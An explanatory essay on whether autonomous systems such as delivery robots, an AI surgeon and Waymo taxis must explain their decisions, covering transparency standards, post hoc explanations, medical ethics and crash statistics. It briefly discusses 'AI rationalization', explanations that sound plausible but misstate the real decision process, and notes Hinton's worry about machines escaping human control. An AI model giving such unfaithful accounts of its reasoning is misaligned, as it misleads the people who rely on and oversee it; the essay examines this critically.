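# Must robots explain their actions? Predictability and opaque competence in autonomous systems

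## What is asked when a robot is asked to explain itself

Autonomous systems are machines and programs that choose their own actions in response to what they sense, with varying amounts of human supervision. Examples include delivery robots, driverless cars, surgical robots and software agents. Some work well even though nobody, including their makers, can say why they act as they do. These are called opaque systems, or black boxes, because people cannot follow how they get from input to action, even with full access to their code. Engineers, philosophers and lawyers disagree about how much this matters. Some think a machine that can hurt people must be able to explain its actions, while others think a good enough test record is sufficient.

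In an invented but ordinary case, a delivery robot reaches a street crossing with the walk signal on and no car in sight. It stops, then crosses forty seconds later. Low sun on wet asphalt had led its camera software to report an approaching vehicle, and a rule in its driving program forbids crossing in front of one.

Five people might ask why the robot stopped. A man behind it with a pushchair wants to know whether to go round it. The operator, who monitors several robots from an office, has to decide whether to leave it alone or steer it across by remote control. The engineer who maintains the software wants to find the fault. If a cyclist rode into the robot while it was stopped, an accident investigator would want to know the order of events. A regulator at the city's licensing office wants to know how often this happens and whether the company should keep its permit.

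### Five questions in one

The man with the pushchair needs to know very little, mainly whether the robot is about to move and whether it needs help. Even this information is often missing. In the field study *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025), nine passers-by walked on because they had not realised that a robot needed help. A screen behind a peephole showed that the robot was stuck and uncertain, and some of the people who looked in and read this then helped it. *Walking with Robots* (2026), which reviews observations from Europe, the United States and South Korea, describes bystanders clearing space for delivery robots, and passers-by in Tallinn helping the ones that got stuck in snow. These observations contradict the usual picture of delivery robots as machines that need nothing from the people around them.

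The operator has little time. When the message "Vehicle reported on the left" appears beside the camera picture, the operator can see within a second or two that the road is empty. A full account of how the software works would arrive too late to be useful.

The engineer needs the detail that the operator can't use. Debugging access means that engineers or investigators can inspect a system's internal states and records to find the cause of a fault. Here that includes the stored image, the camera software's output, the software version, and a way to run the same moment again. A public statement doesn't provide this access. At the end of August 2026, a cluster of robots from the delivery company Coco clogged a Chicago sidewalk. The company blamed a "deployment error" that made several robots reroute at once as they left their station, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up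 Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). That explanation is enough for a runner who had to squeeze past, but an engineer would still want to know what the error was and why the new routes met on one stretch of pavement.

The investigator depends on records that somebody decided to keep before anything went wrong. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft standard from the engineering association IEEE that grades transparency from 0 to 5, separately for each group of people. For investigators, level 1 is a device that records the scene around the robot, and level 2 is a time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and movements. Level 3 puts the log in a common format and adds high-level decisions, level 4 adds the reasons for those decisions, and level 5 adds tools for viewing the log. In the crossing example, a level 2 log would show that the robot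 stopped and what its sensors received, but the log would not have to show that a reported vehicle was the reason until level 4.

A regulator can learn almost nothing from a single stop on one afternoon. Regulators rely on rates and on evidence of validation, meaning tests, trials or field data that show a system performs well enough without explaining how it works. At the lowest level of the draft, certifiers get documents on how the maker tested the robot. Higher levels may require source code, the materials needed to repeat the tests, and details of where the training data came from.

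IEEE has since ratified the standard, as *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes. Its five groups differ slightly from the five people at the crossing. Lawyers and expert witnesses form a separate group, while engineers and operators appear as the people who apply the standard. The standard requires little for bystanders. As Winfield and colleagues describe it, the robot must be recognisable as a machine, and further levels add warnings and notice of the data it collects. The "why did you just do that?" function belongs to the levels for users, which don't cover the man with the pushchair.

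### Explanations, faithful and otherwise

An explanation is an account of why a system did one thing and not another, in terms a given person can use. People who ask why a robot stopped, for example, usually want to know why it stopped instead of crossing. They may ask mostly when something has surprised them, one of the hypotheses that *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) examines with a questionnaire.

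A faithful explanation names the factors that produced the action. For the robot at the crossing, these were the glare, the false report of a vehicle and the rule against crossing. An onlooker might instead repeat the complaint in *The biggest issues with delivery robots are exactly what you'd think* (McClure, 2026) that delivery robots too often don't understand the rules of the road. That explanation sounds plausible, but it would be wrong in this case because the robot correctly applied its rule to a falsely reported vehicle.

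Some designers deliberately give up faithfulness. In *Robot Mindreading and the Problem of Trust*, Páez discusses AI rationalization, a technique from 2018 in which software produces the explanation a human would have given for the same behaviour. The explanation is not meant to represent the real decision process, but it is quick, sounds natural and makes people more comfortable with the machine. Páez comments that "in a sense, we have created lying robots", and adds that such answers are useless for debugging the robot.

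A post hoc explanation is made after the decision, by a separate method or account that played no part in producing it. Rationalization is one kind, but post hoc explanations are not necessarily false. An engineer might use a tool that covers one patch of the camera image at a time and notes which covered patch makes the software stop reporting a vehicle. If the tool points to the bright strip of asphalt, the engineer can check that explanation by darkening the strip in the stored image and running the software again. Without some test like this, nobody can tell whether a post hoc explanation is faithful or merely plausible.

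The alternative is to make the robot interpretable by design, so that its decisions pass through steps people can read. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) sketches a rover of this kind that patrols a nuclear waste store. A logic-based program holds explicit beliefs ("there is an obstacle between A and B") and chooses among plans that people wrote in advance. An operator who asks why the rover went to waypoint C instead of B gets the belief and the rule that triggered the change. A nuclear inspector can ask why the rover can't go to waypoint X, and the program then tests the instruction internally, without moving the rover, and reports the rule that blocks it.

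The rover was still only a design when the paper was written. Its higher-level decisions are readable, but neural networks still handle narrower jobs such as recognising what the camera sees. If the rover had met the same glare as the delivery robot, its explanation would have been "my sensors tell me there is an obstacle". That explanation is faithful about the choice of route but doesn't answer the engineer's question about the camera software.

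### Reliable is one thing, predictable another

Reliability is how often a system does its task correctly under stated conditions. Predictability is how well a given person can tell beforehand what the system will do. People tend to treat them as the same thing, perhaps because they occur together in familiar machines such as lifts and dishwashers.

In Arizona, a delivery robot on its way to a customer rolled into an armed police operation. Officers told it to leave, but it stayed where it was until they had finished, and they had to change their plan for entering the house. Its owners later said that it had behaved as intended by stopping and waiting safely, according to the Romanian outlet Mediafax's *Un robot de livrări a refuzat să părăsească zona*. If the owners are right, the robot surprised the police even though it was doing what its makers intended.

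A robot can also be predictable but incompetent. Suppose a robot that delivers lunches stops at every kerb until somebody lifts it over. Anybody who watched it for one street could predict its behaviour perfectly, but it would hardly ever complete a delivery.

A robot's reliability depends on the machine and its conditions, so two testers who run the same trials should get about the same figure, but its predictability varies from person to person. The engineer who wrote the stopping rule could have predicted what the robot would do in front of the police, while the officers could not. The engineer had a mental model, a working picture of how the system behaves and why, that the officers lacked. Explanations are one way to build such a model. Winfield and colleagues give the example of an elderly person who asks a care robot "what would you do if I fell down?" and learns what to expect.

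A robot can make its actions clear without answering questions about them. The same paper considers a fictional cleaning robot for hospitals and concludes that it needs no function for answering "why" or "what if" questions. The robot has few behaviours, and warning lights and sounds are enough to tell people nearby which one it is performing.

### Why nobody can read a learned network

A programmer might write the stopping rule by hand as "if a vehicle is closer than 30 metres and approaching, wait". Its words have their usual meanings, and an engineer who doubts the rule can find that line in the code and read it.

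A learned network acquires its rule for recognising vehicles through training, and no engineer writes that rule. Engineers start with a large set of adjustable numbers, often many millions, and a collection of images that people have labelled "vehicle" or "no vehicle". The network uses those numbers to turn each image into a score through multiplication and addition. A training procedure compares the score with the label, shifts every number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this over many images. At the end the scores are mostly right, but no single number stands for "wheel" or "headlight" or "glare", because recognising a car depends on all the numbers together. An engineer can print out every number and every multiplication behind the false report and still be unable to explain why wet asphalt looked like a car.

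The distinction between the two kinds of software isn't perfectly sharp. A hand-written program can grow until no single person understands all of it, and a small learned model, such as a decision tree with five branches, is easy to read. Winfield and colleagues record a similar doubt from the drafting of the standard, about whether a system counts as transparent if people can inspect every part of it and still not understand the resulting behaviour.

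Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper *How the Machine 'Thinks'* separates three sources of opacity that the phrase "black box" tends to blur. The first is secrecy, where the company knows how its system works, or could find out, but won't tell. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) expects this with robots, whose makers may treat the details of their decision process as proprietary even when lawyers need them after an accident. The second is lack of technical literacy, since people who can't read code can't understand it even when it is public. The third is scale and complexity, since even experts with full access can't make sense of the millions of numbers involved.

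A court order can end secrecy, and a competent translator can help the man with the pushchair, but neither makes a learned network readable. Only scale and complexity make a system opaque in the strict sense. A company may find it convenient to blame complexity when the obstacle is secrecy.

### Does the machine owe anyone its reasons?

One answer is that a machine trusted with people's safety must be able to give the real reasons for its actions. Tests cover only some conditions, and a machine can pass them by relying on something that may not hold elsewhere. A robot tested only in dry weather may have a perfect record at crossings yet be unable to tell a car from a reflection. The test score would not reveal this, but someone who knows what the camera software responds to could catch it before the robot is used in the rain. If nobody can establish the cause of an accident, the engineer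 can't be sure of having fixed it, and the injured person can't show who was at fault. Winfield and colleagues hold that accountability is impossible without adequate transparency. Páez expects people in law, finance and medicine to insist that the reasons offered match the underlying process, even if other reasons sound sensible.

The opposing view is that tested performance within set limits is enough. A pedestrian's safety depends on how often the robot hits people, and trials measure that directly, whereas an explanation is at best indirect evidence. Suppose a fully readable robot injures someone ten times in a million crossings and an opaque one does so once. Allowing only readable robots on the street would then cause nine more injuries per million crossings. Limits on speed, place and weather, and an operator who can step in, keep the robot in conditions like those of the trials. Explanations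 can also do harm, and Winfield and colleagues themselves cite work in which explanation tools made people over-confident in a model. Defenders of this view add that patients accept surgeons who cannot fully explain their skill.

Much of the disagreement depends on two facts that vary from machine to machine. The first is how closely the robot's tests resemble the conditions in which it is used. The closer the match, the less knowing the robot's reasons adds to safety, though those reasons may still matter for assigning blame. The second is whether the robot's explanations accurately describe how it reached its decisions, because a duty to explain protects nobody if a rationalization can satisfy it.

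On a middle position, the duty to explain depends on who asks and what they can do with the answer. *Think About the Stakeholders First!* (2022) argues that no single approach to transparency serves every group with a stake in a decision-making algorithm, and that designers should decide whom they are informing before they choose a method. Luckcuck and colleagues would vary the detail with the person's role and the time available, so that an operator in an emergency gets a short answer. Páez holds that how much opacity is tolerable depends on how useful the robot is and what is at risk, and he doubts that any formula could weigh the two. On this view, the company owes the engineer full debugging access and the man with the pushchair a signal light, but it need not give him the network's numbers.

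Somebody, often the manufacturer, has to decide in advance what each person could do with an answer, but people's roles can change. If the robot lurches forward and breaks the man's ankle, he becomes a claimant with a lawyer and needs a log that nobody expected him to want. Winfield and colleagues report that when the IEEE standard was being drafted, it was sometimes hard to foresee what a group would want transparency for, and so hard to say what the standard should require. Legislators have settled parts of the question, as in the European rules on driverless cars and on credit decisions.

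## An AI surgeon that cannot explain itself, compared with human professionals

People who would judge AI by its tested performance often take their examples from surgery. One example is usually credited to Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose research on neural networks underlies much of today's AI. A cancer patient has to choose between an AI surgeon that cures 90% of its patients but can't explain how it works and a human surgeon who cures 80% and can explain. The question is whether the law should ban the AI surgeon.

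Out of 1,000 patients, the AI would cure 900 and the human 800, so banning the AI would leave 100 more people uncured. This assumes both surgeons operate on equally sick patients. In a real hospital, the human might get the difficult tumours, and comparing the two cure rates would then be misleading.

David Levy, an expert on chess computers, posed a similar choice in the *Guardian* in 2012, between a human doctor who is right 80% of the time and a computer doctor who is right 95% of the time. *The AI doctor will see you now*, a study of newspaper coverage of medical AI, quotes his remark. Levy was talking about diagnosis, where a human can still check the answer. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* (2023) accepts opaque AI in that role, as a "co-pilot" whose suggestions a doctor can confirm independently, much as a writer reviews the words a spelling checker underlines. An AI surgeon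 leaves less room for such checks, because it will already have made a cut by the time a colleague confirms that the cut was right.

Hinton has given a reason not to expect simple explanations from such systems. In Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)* (2024), he imagines a yes-or-no question on which 600,000 faint regularities in the data point to yes and 300,000 equally faint ones point to no. The answer is clearly yes, but a few regularities can't account for it, and a full explanation would have to go through all 600,000. He thinks people are in much the same position. In the University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives*, he writes a 2 on paper and asks what makes it a two. Whatever features people name, he can show them a two that has none of them, and he thinks radiologists judge scans the same way.

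Hinton still supports regulation. According to Digital Watch's summary of the 2024 interview, he called for a comprehensive regulatory framework and urged governments to require heavy investment in AI safety, modeled on environmental rules for other industries. He also expected political trouble for technologies that reduce a danger without removing it, such as driverless cars that crash less often than people do. About six months earlier, in WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, he had said that it was far too late to stop AI, though he thought it was not unreasonable to want to. His main worries in these interviews are misuse and machines that escape human control, and someone can share them and still think that a well-tested surgical robot doesn't need to explain its actions to patients.

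### Two views of when a doctor may rely on a machine

Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, names the two sides and states them precisely. On the Validation View, a clinician is justified in using an opaque system's output if the system has passed the safety and reliability tests that apply to drugs and medical devices. On the Explanation View, she is justified only if she also gets a post hoc explanation that lets her understand why the system produced that output.

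Validation is sufficient under the Validation View, while explanation is necessary under the Explanation View. The two views therefore disagree only about systems that have passed their tests but come without an explanation, such as the AI surgeon.

The case for the Validation View has three premises:

1. A clinician may prescribe a drug whose mechanism nobody understands, provided that good trials have shown it to be safe and effective.
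2. Good tests can show the same about an opaque AI system.
3. No other difference between the drug and the system affects whether she may rely on it.

If all three hold, she may rely on the system. Holm's own case for the Explanation View runs differently:

1. In many medical decisions, the clinician has to deliberate with a patient, who chooses in the light of her own values.
2. To do that, the clinician must be able to say why one option suits this patient better than the others.
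3. Knowing that a system is usually right doesn't enable her to say it.

Holm borrows an example from the philosophers Bjerring and Busch. An opaque system ranks treatments for a woman with breast cancer, putting removal of both breasts first, and lists the side effects. The woman will want to know why a smaller operation wouldn't do, and her doctor can only reply that the system has a good record. Holm concludes that when doctor and patient decide together, the patient needs an explanation as well as the system's test results, but allows that elsewhere a good record may be enough.

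Surgery involves both sorts of decision. The patient and doctor decide together whether to operate and how much to remove, but the surgeon alone decides where to put each clip, and no patient expects a say in it. Holm's argument therefore gives a strong reason to demand an explanation of the recommendation, but only a weak reason to demand one of the hand movements. Comparing only the two cure rates in the example obscures this difference. A singer might refuse the operation with the 90% cure rate if she was likely to lose her voice. To decide, she would need to know how each operation affects people's voices, and knowing how the network arrived at its advice wouldn't help her much.

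### Would an added explanation help?

A hospital could buy a second program to explain the first one's advice. For scans, such programs often produce a heat map, which colours the areas that most affected the advice. The map does not show which features of those areas mattered. Holm reports the worry that doctors will assume they were the features they would have looked for themselves, and so believe that the machine agrees with them.

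Another method, LIME, fits a simple formula to the opaque system's behaviour around a single case. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, illustrate its weakness with a loan applicant called Steve. The formula might imply that a higher income would have got Steve the loan. Another applicant, Stacey, would get a formula with different numbers, because each formula matches the system only near one case, just as a straight line can follow a curve closely near one point and nowhere else. Babic and colleagues conclude that Steve has received a rationalization of his case and has learned little about how the system decides.

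Holm replies that scientists often simplify. The ideal gas law ignores the forces between molecules and still explains why a sealed tin bursts in a fire. On this view, a simplified explanation is good enough if it correctly predicts what happens when something changes. Engineers can test that, as with the darkened strip of asphalt at the robot's crossing. If the heat map points to the edge of a tumour, altering that edge in the stored scan should alter the advice. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) makes the more modest claim that imperfect explanations don't solve the black box problem but can still improve doctors' working understanding of a system and raise the accuracy of doctor and system together.

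### Aspirin, lithium and software updates

The first premise of the Validation View draws most on *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, by the philosopher Alex John London (2019). London examines an old demand that a computer adviser justify its recommendations from the principles of its field. Meeting that demand requires a causal model of the field, which medicine often lacks. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. Lithium has steadied patients' moods for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) disagree with London and quote his conclusion that "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice".

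The conclusion has a condition attached. London objects to giving up accuracy when there is no concrete assurance that patients gain something in return. If an explanation led to better treatment, it would count as such a gain, so he and his critics disagree partly about facts. (Whether readable systems have to be less accurate at all is a further dispute.)

New drugs usually face randomised controlled trials, in which chance decides who gets the drug and who gets the alternative. An AI surgeon could face one too, and about 200 patients in each group would normally be enough to tell a 90% cure rate from an 80% one. But medical software often reaches hospitals with less testing. In the United States, makers get most AI devices cleared by showing that they are substantially equivalent to a product already on sale, frequently without a new clinical trial. In *A recipe to save lives*, David Naylor,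 a physician and former president of the University of Toronto, argues that most medical AI consists of diagnostic tests and predictive indices, which can't reasonably go through the same type of testing as drugs, although somebody still has to validate them and assess their impact. Exempting a program that reads scans from drug-style testing may be sensible, but many products have never had the tests that the second premise describes.

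Updates are a bigger problem. Unlike a lithium tablet, which contains the same compound today as it did in 1975, a network changes when it is retrained, and a version that does better on average may do worse on some group of patients. Cancer researchers commonly follow patients for five years before they speak of a cure, so by the time anybody knew that the AI surgeon cured 90%, that figure would apply to software at least five years old.

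The maker could freeze the software, which would make it comparable to a drug again but give up five years of improvements. As a compromise, the US Food and Drug Administration lets a maker include its planned updates, and how it will test them, in the original application. Those updates then need no new permission. The evidence for a later version is the maker's own testing plus whatever still applies from the earlier version's patients. Human surgeons change as well, and an 80% cure rate describes their past performance. But they tend to change slowly, and colleagues working beside them can notice.

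Hatherley and colleagues also argue that better diagnoses don't automatically produce healthier patients, because doctors may ignore or misread the software. This is a good reason not to infer that patients benefit from a diagnostic program's accuracy score alone. It is a weaker objection to using the AI surgeon, because a cure rate already measures what happened to patients, at least in the hospitals that took part in the trial.

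The most important difference is what the doctor knows. A psychiatrist can't say how lithium acts on the brain, but she can say she chose it for this man because he has had three manic episodes and lithium prevented relapses in trials with patients like him. If an opaque system chooses the drug, she can't give that reason either. London's comparison therefore works best for a robot with fixed software that carries out a well-trialled operation recommended by a human, and worst for a frequently updated system that decides who should have which operation.

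### How well people explain themselves

The surgical example assumes that the human surgeon can explain how she works. Hinton doubts that experts have much of this ability. In the WNYC interview, he says that experienced doctors look at a patient and know what is wrong without much reasoning. Asked about writing, he says that an author can make up a story afterwards about why a particular word came to mind, and that the story has some truth in it but is not the whole truth.

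In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe a study in which 52 people at a stall in a shop judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best. The pairs were identical. People favoured the pair on the far right over the pair on the far left by almost four to one, so position affected the choice. When the experimenters asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position. When they asked directly whether it could have had an effect, almost everyone said no.

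In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials the experimenter then used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap immediately on 13% of the 354 manipulated trials, and on no more than 26% when later claims to have noticed were included. Those who didn't notice generally explained a choice they hadn't made, and some cited details that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. The researchers called the effect choice blindness.

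These results are uncomfortable for anybody who wants machines to explain themselves as people do, but the experiments differ from surgery. The stockings were identical, so any reason for preferring one pair based on quality had to be wrong. Little depended on either choice, and nobody had trained for it. A surgeon who decides to remove a lymph node has spent years learning what counts as a reason to do so, and the scan and the laboratory report can show that she is wrong. The experiments show that sincere explanations can be false and that the speaker may be unable to tell, but they don't measure how often this happens to surgeons.

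### Is it a double standard?

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, John Zerilli and colleagues (2019) use psychological findings of this kind to argue against demanding more from machines than from people. As Peters (2022) describes their argument in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, people are often wrong about their own motives and invent reasons afterwards, yet society accepts those reasons. They conclude that it would be unfair to reject a machine's equally approximate reasons and insist on a complete causal account.

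Zerilli later made this testable by proposing that a machine's explanations should let people predict its behaviour at least as well as human explanations let them predict human behaviour. To compare the two surgeons without examining the inner workings of either, a researcher could give other doctors each surgeon's explanations of past decisions and ask them to predict what that surgeon would do in new cases.

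Peters objects that the argument moves too quickly from "people are frequently mistaken" to "people are never more transparent than machines". He adds that giving a reason also influences what a person does later. A surgeon who tells a patient "I'm leaving the ovary because you want children" has committed herself. She will tend to act in line with what she said, in this operation and in later ones, partly because others now expect it. Even if her statement described her thoughts poorly at the time, it can become a good guide to what she does next. An add-on program that explains a robot's choices does not change how the robot behaves. Peters claims only that this difference makes human decisions more transparent in some cases, and he leaves open that machines may be more trustworthy overall.

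Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making*, accept that a double standard exists and argue that it is justified in some situations. Two practical differences support their view. A surgeon's bad habit harms only her own patients, while a fault in software used by 500 hospitals recurs in all of them. Engineers can also change software far more directly than anyone can change a surgeon, so knowing the cause of an error is more useful when software made it. However, the first difference also supports the opposing view, because 500 hospitals produce enough results to expose a rare fault within months, if somebody collects them, whereas one surgeon might not see enough cases in a career.

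Ross (2022) argues in *AI and the expert* that both sides are wrong to compare the machine with an ordinary person whose reasons most people could follow, since nobody expects that of specialists. People act responsibly when they leave their homes because meteorologists forecast a hurricane, even if they don't understand the forecast. A patient would need something like medical training to follow her doctor's reasoning completely. Ross thinks people want transparency mainly as a sign that a process deserves trust. If there are other ways to establish that, opaque AI may be acceptable even when much is at stake.

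The comparison is weak in one respect, because other specialists can follow much of a surgeon's reasoning even when patients cannot. If a surgeon proposes something odd, a second surgeon can ask why and recognise a bad answer. With an opaque system, the second surgeon can compare its results with other results but cannot follow its reasoning any better than the patient can. A patient who trusts the system therefore relies entirely on records of its performance, while a surgeon's patient also relies on colleagues who understand the work.

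### Good reasons without real reasons

Babic and colleagues propose that we stop asking why the machine acted. They separate motivating reasons, which moved somebody to act, from normative reasons, which show that the act was right. In their example, John donates blood to find out whether he has an infection, because that is less trouble than seeing his doctor. His motive explains the donation but doesn't justify it, since he could have seen his doctor without putting anyone at risk. Babic and colleagues think post hoc programs are meant to provide motivating reasons but can't. People can supply normative reasons without knowing how the machine reached its decision.

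Courts already work roughly this way. A US appeals judge normally checks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are legally sound and doesn't try to find out what actually motivated the decision. Babic and colleagues apply this to a queue for kidneys in which a program ranks a man called Tom 57th. The hospital owes Tom an explanation of why that place is fair, based on need, the likely success of a transplant and expected years of life. Suppose the top 50 places all went to white patients in their fifties in poor health, and the bottom 50 to healthy Black patients in their twenties, including Tom. The list alone would show that the ranking was very hard to defend.

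They also show that understanding a system can destroy trust in it. In another of their examples, a completely readable program allocates organs fairly, except that it lowers the chances of people who drive red sports cars. A patient who read the code would rightly trust the program less.

This is persuasive for single acts in surgery. A panel of surgeons can watch a video of the robot at work and judge whether it put a clip in the right place. The argument is weaker when somebody has to predict the next operation. A robot that finds the right duct because of the way the light falls in one theatre would satisfy the panel every time until the hospital changed its lamps. Babic and colleagues require a system to be reliable as well as justifiable, so they depend on validation to detect this dependence on lighting, which works only if somebody tests the robot under different lamps.

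### What stands behind a surgeon's word

A surgeon passes examinations and works for years under supervision before she operates alone, and a medical board can take away her licence. Similarly, a regulator can approve a machine and later order it off the market, which removes every copy at once. *Artificial Intelligence in Surgery* (2020) lists the implications of autonomous robots for accreditation as an open question. One difficulty is that a surgeon's licence covers emergencies that no examiner thought of, because examiners assume that a competent person will recognise that something is wrong and call for help. A device's approval covers a stated use, and the tests have to establish separately whether the device will stop when it should.

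Liability gives a surgeon something to lose when she says that an operation is worth the risk, because carelessness may bring a lawsuit and end her career. A robot has nothing to lose, so the maker, the hospital or a supervising surgeon has to bear the loss, and opacity makes it harder to decide which. *The AI-enhanced surgeon*, by Cahill, Duffourc and Gerke, treats opaque models as a problem for both patient safety and the surgeon's legal position. A surgeon who followed the machine's advice can't say why the advice was reasonable, and one who rejected it may have to defend that choice if the patient dies. Joshua Rothman, who interviewed Hinton for *The New Yorker*, says in the WNYC programme that a doctor may not dare to disagree on record with a huge neural network even when she thinks it is wrong. *Critical Engagement* (2025) proposes designing models so that doctors can understand how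 they reach a recommendation well enough to challenge it.

Human surgeons also have a duty to answer questions. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of the material risks of a treatment and of reasonable alternatives. This duty to disclose risks and alternatives is narrower than the word "explain" suggests, and a hospital with good records of the AI surgeon's results could tell a patient much of this information without understanding the network.

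Good records don't answer every question a family might ask. According to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026), a lack of openness about why treatment is ending contributes to disputes. Relatives want to know whether doctors are stopping because treatment can no longer work or because someone else needs the bed, and a more accurate forecast of death doesn't answer that question.

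After something goes wrong, people can also ask a human surgeon questions that nobody prepared for. Her answers may be mistaken, as the stockings experiment suggests, but a lawyer or a colleague can compare them with the notes and ask again. A machine can have an approval and an insured owner, but people can't question it this way unless its makers gave it logs, replay tools or some way to answer. Even then, its answers may be rationalizations.

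### What the public says it wants

In *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Anne-Marie Nussberger and colleagues report seven studies with 2,475 participants. People consistently liked AI whose decisions they could understand, and they rated interpretability as more important when the stakes were high or the AI was distributing something scarce. But when they had to trade interpretability against accuracy, they put accuracy first, even under those conditions. On this evidence, many people would like the AI surgeon to explain itself but would still choose it for its accuracy if it couldn't.

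This fits with a citizens' jury study that Hatherley and colleagues cite, in which participants were less inclined to put interpretability ahead of accuracy in health care than in other fields. People may think that a diagnosis has a right answer, while a decision about a job also has to be fair.

*Public Awareness of and Attitudes Toward the Use of AI in Pathology* (2025) found that people who commented on AI in cancer diagnosis largely supported it as an assistant, provided that humans oversaw it. One 64-year-old woman wanted both AI and pathologists in the early days, to check the diagnoses. In *Patients' Views on AI for Risk Prediction in Shared Decision-Making* (2023), patients interviewed about knee replacements saw the decision to operate as a partnership with their surgeon, and some regarded AI as a kind of second opinion.

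Neither study made people give up accuracy to keep the human, so they don't contradict Nussberger and colleagues. But they suggest that the surgical example leaves out the option many patients would choose, an AI with a surgeon in charge of it. That option is better than the AI alone only if the surgeon corrects more mistakes than she introduces, which a hospital would have to measure.

### Eight pig gallbladders

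In July 2025, Ji Woong Kim, Axel Krieger and colleagues, most of them at Johns Hopkins University, published *SRT-H* in *Science Robotics*. Their robot performed one phase of a gallbladder removal, a sequence of 17 tasks in which it found the duct and the artery that connect the gallbladder to the body, closed them with clips and cut between the clips. The team tested it on eight gallbladders from dead pigs, none of which it had been trained on. It completed the sequence on all eight without human help, though more slowly than an expert surgeon.

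An earlier robot from Krieger's group, STAR, stitched the intestines of living pigs in 2022. It needed specially marked tissue and followed a preset surgical plan. SRT-H instead learned from recordings of surgeons operating on pig gallbladders, with captions naming each task. This training made it more adaptable than STAR, able to handle organs of different shapes and correct its own mistakes. SRT-H is also more opaque, because no engineer wrote the rules it follows.

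The robot is some way from the surgeon in the example. It operated on dead tissue, which doesn't bleed or move with breathing, it did only part of an operation, and there was no disease to cure. Eight attempts is also a small sample, even though all eight succeeded. A robot with the 80% success rate of the human surgeon in the example would still succeed in all eight about one time in six.

SRT-H is partly readable, however. It consists of two learned networks. The upper one takes in camera images and produces a short instruction in ordinary English, such as to clip the duct or to move an arm slightly to the left. The lower one turns the instruction and the images into movements. A surgeon can read the instruction and replace it with a spoken one while the robot is working. Because the instruction steers the lower network, Peters's objection to explanations that have no effect on the machine's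 behavior applies only in part.

The surgeon reads the robot's next step but not the reasons for it. One of the most feared errors in human gallbladder surgery is cutting the main bile duct after mistaking it for the smaller duct that leads to the gallbladder. If the robot did this, the record would show a correct instruction to clip the smaller duct, followed by a clip on the main one. An engineer would still have to find out why the network had confused the two.

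## What Waymo's driving record can and cannot show

Driverless taxis provide a far larger sample than the eight gallbladders. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, according to its published safety data. About a third of those miles were in Phoenix and most of the rest in San Francisco and Los Angeles, with smaller shares in Austin and Atlanta. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes the company as saying it drives more than 4 million miles a week. Waymo's passengers get no account of how the software decides, but they can look at the results.

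### The comparison with human drivers

Companies that run automated cars in the United States must report their crashes to the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Waymo divides the number of crashes it has reported by the miles driven and compares the result with the rate for human drivers in the same places.

| Crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
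|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | −95% |

Over the same distance, average human drivers would have been in about 58 crashes that killed or seriously injured somebody. The published figures imply that Waymo's cars were in three. Chance strongly affects so small a count, and three crashes are compatible with a long-run average of about 0.6 to 8.8 (a 95% confidence interval). Even at the top of that range, Waymo's rate would be about 85% below the human rate. The count could still rise, because Waymo relies on police reports to decide which crashes were serious and lists a case as unknown if it hasn't obtained the report.

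The human crash rates come from police records and estimates of miles driven in the same counties, and they cover only passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways. People crash more in dense districts, so the researchers give more weight to the areas where Waymo's cars drive most. They also raise the human injury rate because police never hear about roughly a third of injury crashes. They don't adjust the rates for crashes that deploy airbags or cause serious injuries, which probably makes human drivers look a little safer than they are.

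Waymo's advantage varies with the type of crash. At the human rate, its cars would have been in 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but they were in 15. For pedestrians the figures are 93 and 7. The gap is much smaller for rear-end crashes, with 169 expected and 88 recorded. These make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. The counts include crashes regardless of fault, so they don't show how often another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind and how often a Waymo hit the car in front.

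### Who has checked the figures

Much of this analysis is Waymo's own. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed paper by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, sets out the method for eleven crash types at 56.7 million miles. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, used liability claims instead of crash reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) recounts that study's finding that, over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than the general driving population. The reductions were 86% and 90% when the comparison was limited to people driving recent cars, which have better safety equipment.

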